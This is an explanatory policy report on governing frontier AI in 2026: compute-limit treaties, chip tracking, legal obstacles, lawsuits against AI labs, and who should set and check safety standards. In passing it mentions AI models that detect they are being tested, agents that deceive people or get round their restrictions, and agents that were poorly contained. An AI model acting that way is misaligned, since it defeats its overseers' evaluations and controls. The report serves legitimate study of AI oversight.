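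New chips are fairly easy to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print them. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in 12 days and carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. The draft therefore depends heavily on informants and on governments' willingness to search their own territory.

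Inspectors at declared sites would use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check that the chips were only running existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the rules could require operators to use slow cables. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

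The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or help spread training across many sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to track, but they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new kind of AI. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

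If a government suspected a secret project in another country, it could request an inspection, and that country would have to give access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, and the council's first two members are America and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side would still have its satellites and spies, but it would lack the proof that an inspection was supposed to provide.

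Countries would normally respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, which the other parties agree not to treat as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat of a strike might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against China or the United States, and carrying it out could start a catastrophic war.

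### How cheaper training wears the limits down

The size of the permitted cluster determines how quickly somebody could break the rules without being noticed. A cluster of *N* chips completes *C* operations in

*t* = *C*/(*N* × *s* × *u*) seconds,

where *s* is each chip's top speed and *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed, using low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Few people would wait two years to train an illegal model.

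But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that once took 10²⁴ operations takes 10²⁴/3*ʸ* operations after *y* years.

| Years after the limits are set | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
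| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A couple of months later, the run would take fewer than 10²² operations and require no permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

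Better hardware also makes a prohibition harder to enforce. The draft limits clusters by computing power, so faster chips don't allow anyone a more powerful cluster. But they make a permitted cluster cheaper to buy, and they make an illegal one harder to find because it is smaller and uses less electricity.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly to slow this erosion. If their restrictions cut the yearly gain from a factor of three to 1.5, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take just over 11 years instead of four. The technical body could also lower the thresholds, but that would eventually subject home computers to inspection. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

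The draft lets people run existing models fairly freely because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. That assumption is already out of date, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. An agreement signed today would need to monitor what models are used for as well as what people train. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring use would be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

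### Two designs that ask for less

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that permits development above a computing threshold as long as it passes audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would test each model during development, and accredited firms would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set the threshold. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

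Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that governments should prohibit some AI development, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general systems. He wants an international rule for prohibited work but would leave much of the rest to individual countries. He would enforce the rules mainly through the chips themselves. A chip could report its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence.

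| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No training above 10²⁴ operations, with narrow exceptions | Training above a threshold may continue unless audits find unacceptable risk | No runaway to superintelligence; other powerful AI under management |
| Who decides | America and China, by consensus | National safety institutes | Governments, jointly for prohibited work |
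| Main way to check | Inspectors at declared sites | Audits, reports from cloud companies, chip tracking | Security features in chips |

The conditional treaty would be easier for governments to accept because nobody would have to stop building at the outset. But it works only if the institutes can recognise an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the UK AI Security Institute's warning that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

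Aguirre's approach could make inspections less intrusive, but probably not soon. He points out that similar security features already work well in phones, but a phone mostly has to resist thieves, while an AI chip would have to resist a government that could take it apart in a laboratory. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand states, so they would begin with human inspectors. Someone would also need the power to withhold licences. China would be unlikely to buy chips that America could switch off, and America would object to China having that power.

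### Obstacles inside the United States

Congress could impose a halt over Trump's veto only with many Republican votes. A treaty would need two-thirds of senators, and only the president can negotiate and ratify one.

Even with a willing president, a licensing law would face constitutional challenges. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Scher and colleagues think the government could acquire chips this way, but their draft mostly leaves the chips with their owners, under monitoring. A company might argue that forbidding the main use of a multibillion-dollar data centre also counts as taking it.

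The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to licensing research. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, and computer code can count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled against a licensing system for publishing encryption code, although the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. A limit on data-centre operations would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge because it looks more like a rule about conduct, while a ban on publishing a more efficient training method is much closer to what the panel rejected.

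Nuclear secrecy is a weak precedent for restricting AI research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled on this "born secret" doctrine. The research restrictions therefore have the weakest legal basis of anything in the draft, but without them the computing limits would lose their effect much faster.

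#### The lawsuit of November 2026

Campaigners have also turned to the courts, which can act without the president's signature. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic among five firms sued over AI control claims* names the nonprofits as Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI.

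*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and threatening other people's computer systems. They also argue that a developer can't escape responsibility by saying its AI acted autonomously.

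Head Topics' *Advocacy Groups Sue Five AI Companies to Halt New Model Development* reports that legal experts expect the suit to be hard to win, because courts rarely halt a new technology without clear proof of imminent harm. The nonprofits can cite an actual break-in, but a judge who accepted that OpenAI had contained its agents badly could order better containment instead of a freeze on development.

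The proposed order would bind only five companies, so it is also vulnerable to the rivalry argument. Each company would stop at a different level, and a Chinese developer or an American one outside the case could eventually pass them all. The judge would also have to decide whether a model that was better at coding but worse at biology was "more capable".

Some states have asked for narrower orders. In September, as part of a suit over harm to children, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would be a prohibition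 until safety is shown, limited to one company and one kind of system.

### Obstacles abroad

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI".

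InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement left out the channel's starting date, the incidents that would trigger a warning and the information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release.

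None of this limits what either country may build, and McGuire thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building, so a warning channel could be an early step towards the agreement they propose. Political support can change quickly. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Four months later, the two presidents announced a dialogue.

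Middle powers, meaning countries with influence but no leading AI industry, could make access to their markets conditional on safety. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries with adequate AI rules. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a way to enforce them.

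A large enough group of countries could make unsafe products much less profitable. But a company can use a dangerous model internally without selling it, and a military project doesn't need customers. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage, because every developer of frontier AI depends on chips that ASML and TSMC help to make. But using that leverage against the United States or China would be very risky, especially for Taiwan.

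A British minister has claimed that superintelligence is already effectively banned in the UK. Even if that is legally correct, a British ban could do little alone because, as Aguirre notes, developers can generally avoid a local prohibition by moving.

### What compulsory safeguards would also need

Compulsory safeguards face the same detection problem. A government can't audit a training run, or impose a waiting period after it, unless it knows the run took place. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty therefore includes chip tracking, reports from cloud companies and inspections, even though it permits most development. Cheaper training would also make its threshold less effective, and developers in countries that hadn't signed the treaty could ignore it.

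However, safeguards don't require governments to police research papers or maintain a halt for decades. They also give developers less reason to cheat. A company that evades a 90-day wait gains at most 90 days, whereas one that evades a worldwide ban may become the only builder of superintelligence.

A ban on all large training runs is easier to enforce than safeguards in one respect. An inspector who finds a large run doesn't have to work out whether it was safe, whereas enforcing safeguards requires judging the model and its protections, using tests that the model may detect.

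## Why keep developers away from setting safety standards?

Whether a law permits AI development or forbids it, somebody has to choose the safety tests and decide what counts as passing. For frontier AI, that is still mostly the developer. Critics object to this even when they think the developer is honest.

### How a developer's interests get into a standard

Suppose launching a model would earn its developer $2 billion but might cause a catastrophe that costs society $500 billion. If the profit is the only benefit, society should accept a risk of up to 0.4%, since 0.4% of $500 billion is $2 billion. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the developer is worth $100 billion, the launch is a good bet for its shareholders at any risk up to 2%. A standard that allowed a 1% risk would therefore suit the developer, even though that is more than double the risk society should accept.

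The developer also knows more than outsiders do. It has seen the training data, the failed experiments and the results it left out of its published report. An outsider who suspects that a standard is too weak usually has to ask the developer for the evidence.

A developer that chooses what to measure can also make a model look safe without falsifying anything. Suppose there are ten reasonable tests for a dangerous ability, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each one. If an outside body picks one test in advance, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer runs all ten and reports only the best result, the chance that it has a pass to report is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Real tests overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but choosing a test after seeing the results would still help the developer a lot.

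Competition makes all this worse. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in an article it excerpted (CNAS, 2024) that one company's irresponsible practices could spread to its rivals by weakening their reasons to be careful.

There are several ways to remove these advantages. An outside body could write the standard, which would stop the developer from setting a lenient limit, but the developer might still run the tests. Outside testers could run the tests, though perhaps against a standard the developer wrote. Or the law could change who chooses and pays the testers, so that they don't lose business for writing a harsh report. Other industries have divided these jobs in different ways.

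| Case | Who writes the standard | Who checks compliance | Who chooses and pays the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat, old system | Government | Private auditors | The factory |
| Factories in Gujarat, experiment | Government | Private auditors, with repeat measurements | Researchers assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund |
| US nuclear reactors since 1975 | A federal commission | The commission's inspectors | The commission, which now recovers most of its costs in fees |
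| US company audits since 2002 | A supervised board | Private auditors, whom the board inspects | The company |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A federal agency | Largely Boeing employees acting for the agency | Boeing |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

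The old system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, had to renew it every two years, and could lose it for filing a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

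- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of factories as violating the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but it didn't end the cheating, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

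Earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. The experiment gives some reason for optimism, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Since the auditors were the same, the improvement came from the incentives.

Factories also responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories reduced theirs, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of the factories. Honest reports might have achieved much less without a regulator willing to act on them. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

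The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but they didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a fixed fee from a central fund does little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor.

The government's pollution limits stayed the same throughout the experiment, so it is evidence for changing who chooses, pays and checks the testers, but not direct evidence about who should write the standard. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and expect a similar reading. Two teams testing a model may get different results because one is better at drawing out its abilities, and the model may detect that both are testing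 it.

### Reactors, accounts and aircraft

#### Dividing the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it. According to the official history of its successor, critics thought the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development to a separate agency.

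In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. John Kemeny's presidential commission investigated and found evidence that the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional attitude still influenced its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This shows that dividing an agency doesn't immediately change how its staff think, especially when the new regulator inherits them. The accident doesn't show whether the division made reactors safer, because nobody knows what the Atomic Energy Commission would have done, and it had itself approved the reactor's construction in 1969.

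The law separated one part of government from another, so it is only indirect evidence about keeping companies out of standard-setting. But it is relevant to proposals that would put AI safety under the US Department of Commerce, whose main job is to promote American business.

#### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. At the time, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, and firms reviewed one another's work.

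The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved both jobs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can also fine auditors. Only two of its five members may be accountants. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the act.

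The board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. A poor audit also doesn't mean the accounts were false. Still, the firms' reviews of one another had rarely been this critical.

It is harder to show that the inspections improved audits, because the law applied to every American firm at once. But some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so researchers can compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the board could inspect with those it could not. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that the auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail. The two groups' countries may differ in other ways, but this is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

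Some of the board's staff also passed confidential lists of upcoming inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which used them to improve the audits that inspectors would look at. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

#### Letting Boeing check Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes America's safety rules for aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certifying that a design complies. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor led a new flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly.

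The 2020 final report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee described what had gone wrong with the delegation. Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, a result the pilot called catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. The report also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

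A public standard therefore gave passengers limited protection when the manufacturer controlled the information about whether it had met the standard. But the case can't show that government engineers would have found the fault, or that delegation always fails. American regulators have relied on delegation for decades, while flying became far safer. Congress tightened the system in December 2020, partly by giving the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf, but kept delegation because the agency could not replace all of the manufacturers' expertise.

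### What developers know, and what independent bodies get wrong

The same shortage of expertise is the best practical argument for letting AI developers help to write standards. They have trained the models, and they can pay engineers far more than a government can. An outside body that ignored them might require tests that a new model had already made useless. But developers can supply the evidence and argue about it in public while an outside body decides, provided that body has enough access and expert staff to notice what the developers leave out.

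Making standard-setters independent of developers doesn't guarantee good decisions. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This regulatory capture can happen without bribes. Companies have much more at stake in the rules than any one member of the public, so officials hear from them much more. Officials may also hope to work for those companies later.

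The NRC came close to a disaster this way. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the commission let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before they would order a shutdown. Although the NRC was formally separate from the industry, the burden of proof fell on those who were worried about the reactor's safety.

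#### The industry that inspected itself

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

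INPO has a good reputation, and reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, and owners make more money from a reactor that keeps running, so it is unclear from the trend how much INPO contributed. INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential, which may encourage frankness but makes its claims hard to check. It also did not prevent the near miss at Davis-Besse.

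Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a sympathetic history of INPO, is named for the risk that an accident at one plant could close all the others. This risk gave companies a reason to police one another's safety. But INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. Its criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the NRC found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

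AI developers are partly in the same position as nuclear companies, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But most nuclear companies in the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories, so careful companies did not lose customers to careless ones. AI companies compete directly, and no regulator is prepared to shut down those that ignore their peers. The example of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, is a good reason to add an industry body to a strong regulator, but not to replace the regulator with one.

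### How AI companies influence the rules

Some research suggests that AI companies have more influence on policy than their lobbying alone would give them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, as a way companies influence policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy, and ten named academic capture, in which researchers depend on companies for money or access. These are informed opinions about how influence works, not measurements of how many decisions companies changed.

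Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Spending shows how much effort the company is putting into lobbying, but not which policies it is asking for.

#### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. The company confirmed this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to independent evaluation.

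Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would need a court order. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

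Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California law. California uses them mainly to decide which risks a company must assess and report, but Anthropic would use them to decide when the government may step in. A threshold that is reasonable for reporting may be much too high for intervening in an emergency. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold.

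The rules for evaluators look a lot like Gujarat's old system. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, objected that the evaluators would not need a government licence. He expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price", according to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

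Licensing alone might not help much, however. Gujarat's auditors were certified, but 29% of their readings were still falsely compliant. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a rival proposal, a discussion draft that would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The licence would set a minimum standard, but the proposal has part of the same weakness as Gujarat's system because developers would still hire their own auditors.

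In October, Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and rated it above the House proposal on auditors' access to information. But he thought it weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, mainly because the draft gave regulators little power to write rules or stop a model in an emergency. He added that even someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers if they expected a president to abuse them. The export controls on Fable had given Anthropic reason to worry about such abuse.

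#### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics two days after the leak. He said the draft turned the company's June framework into legislative language and didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, were not ready to become law. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, which Mowshowitz accepts is a big improvement on earlier proposals.

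Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to stop "evaluator shopping". A Russian news report of 22 October, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов по безопасности* (2026), said the company had not yet produced a final version.

#### Bullock's charge

Bullock became much harsher when Amodei published his five principles on 30 November. He liked the essay but argued that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. The October draft, the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, did few of the things the essay asked for. He concluded that Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with wanting to race towards self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible, Common Dreams reports.

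The comparison between the essay and the draft is fair. In the essay, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, but the draft would have overridden some of the states' most important rules. He also wants regulators to hold back models that are too capable for their safeguards even when there is no imminent danger, whereas the draft required one.

Bullock goes too far when he says that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying fits his description. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that in June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Later that year, Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly support California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. A company that simply wanted to avoid oversight would have had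 little reason to do either. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so this record is consistent with the narrower charge that Anthropic supports transparency more readily than rules that could stop the company.

Amodei replied to the general concern in the essay, promising to make getting his principles passed one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, but says he would love to be wrong. He has proposed testing this by writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether the company supports it.

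### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Other critics suspect that AI companies want strict rules because the rules will hurt their competitors more. David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, while he was advising Trump on AI. According to The Decoder, Amodei replied that SB 53 leaves startups out because it affects only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

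Sacks made a similar complaint about the October 2026 draft. HotAir, a conservative site hostile to Anthropic, explains that the draft counts a model as frontier if its training used 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. In his November essay, Amodei denied any intention to burden smaller companies and said the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Anthropic's June framework had a computing threshold and also revenue and spending conditions. Few startups will have to comply if the final bill keeps those conditions, but Sacks's objection becomes much stronger if it doesn't.

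Even if small companies are exempt, safety standards set by large developers could limit competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. They are also cheaper to run, and many are Chinese. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are asking for a slowdown just as these rivals undercut their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

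Loke believes the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxiety, and von Thun says many of their views are sincerely held. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance between moral and commercial interests in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they could sell more. The bootleggers' profits gave people a reason to check who had written the details of the bans, but didn't prove the Baptists wrong.

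AI safety standards can specify what a developer must be able to do after release. Suppose a law required every developer to monitor its users and withdraw a dangerous model on demand. A company that sells access through its own computers could comply, but one that had published its model's weights could not. The requirement makes sense for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. For a model that mostly writes emails, it would protect the leading companies from cheaper competitors and make almost nobody safer. Companies stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on which models the law covers, which is a good reason not to let any of them decide.

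## Who would set and check the standards for frontier AI?

By December 2026, several schemes for outside scrutiny of AI developers existed in law, contracts or draft. They differ in who pays, who writes the standard, who runs the tests, who can block a model and who hears appeals. None of those already running in the United States lets an outsider block a model.

### Hassabis's standards body

The most discussed proposal is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. It suggests that the United States create a standards body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a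 lot of computing power and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

The body would first decide which models to cover. A model would count as frontier if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and kept updating. The rules could apply to foreign models and to ones that anyone can download, but weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt.

The body would then write the tests, working with federal agencies and the government's National Laboratories on those that concern national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and attempts by AI agents to deceive people or get round their own restrictions. Hassabis expects the body to revise the tests about every three months at first. It would start by consulting developers, but later write "held-out" tests, which developers have not seen and so can't train their models to pass.

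Taking part would be voluntary at first, and developers would share each model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, and a developer whose model might fail would have an incentive to argue that they weren't.

The compulsory test would apply only to deployment, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and nor would Amodei's June plan. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. A slowdown could affect training too, but he doesn't describe how it would work. Developers that agreed to slow down together might need protection from competition law.

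Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's June proposal for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Many of the people Hassabis's body would regulate liked his plan. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and his head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Altman and Musk also praised it, but that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

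Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write for the Council on Foreign Relations that within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan. But in September the White House adopted a much lighter voluntary accord, and in early December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the FINRA model among proposed ideas.

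### Who supervises FINRA, and who trusts its funding?

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches for market manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, closely supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules and can change existing ones. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to a panel inside FINRA, then the SEC, and finally a federal court.

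This supervision is part of what makes FINRA lawful. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't use so much government power unsupervised. A private AI body that blocked a model on its own authority could face the same challenge. Hassabis wants federal oversight, but he doesn't name an agency or describe an appeals process. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built over nearly a century, but Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier AI.

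Some advocates of separation mainly worry that a company could punish a regulator by withholding money. Industry funding addresses this worry if the law makes every developer pay and someone other than the developers sets the rate, because a company then can't cut its contribution after a harsh decision. Hassabis doesn't say whether developers would have to pay during the voluntary stage, when this protection would matter most.

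Other advocates object to the relationship between a self-regulatory body and its members. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC overseeing it. Better Markets expects an AI equivalent without such an agency above it to be even weaker. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a broader system.

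A frontier AI body might also have only six member companies to fund it, while FINRA has more than 3,000. If each paid an equal share, the body would lose a sixth of its income if one left the market or fell below the benchmarks. Even a compulsory fee would therefore give the body some reason to keep its members in business. A reserve fund, or a budget fixed several years ahead, would weaken that incentive.

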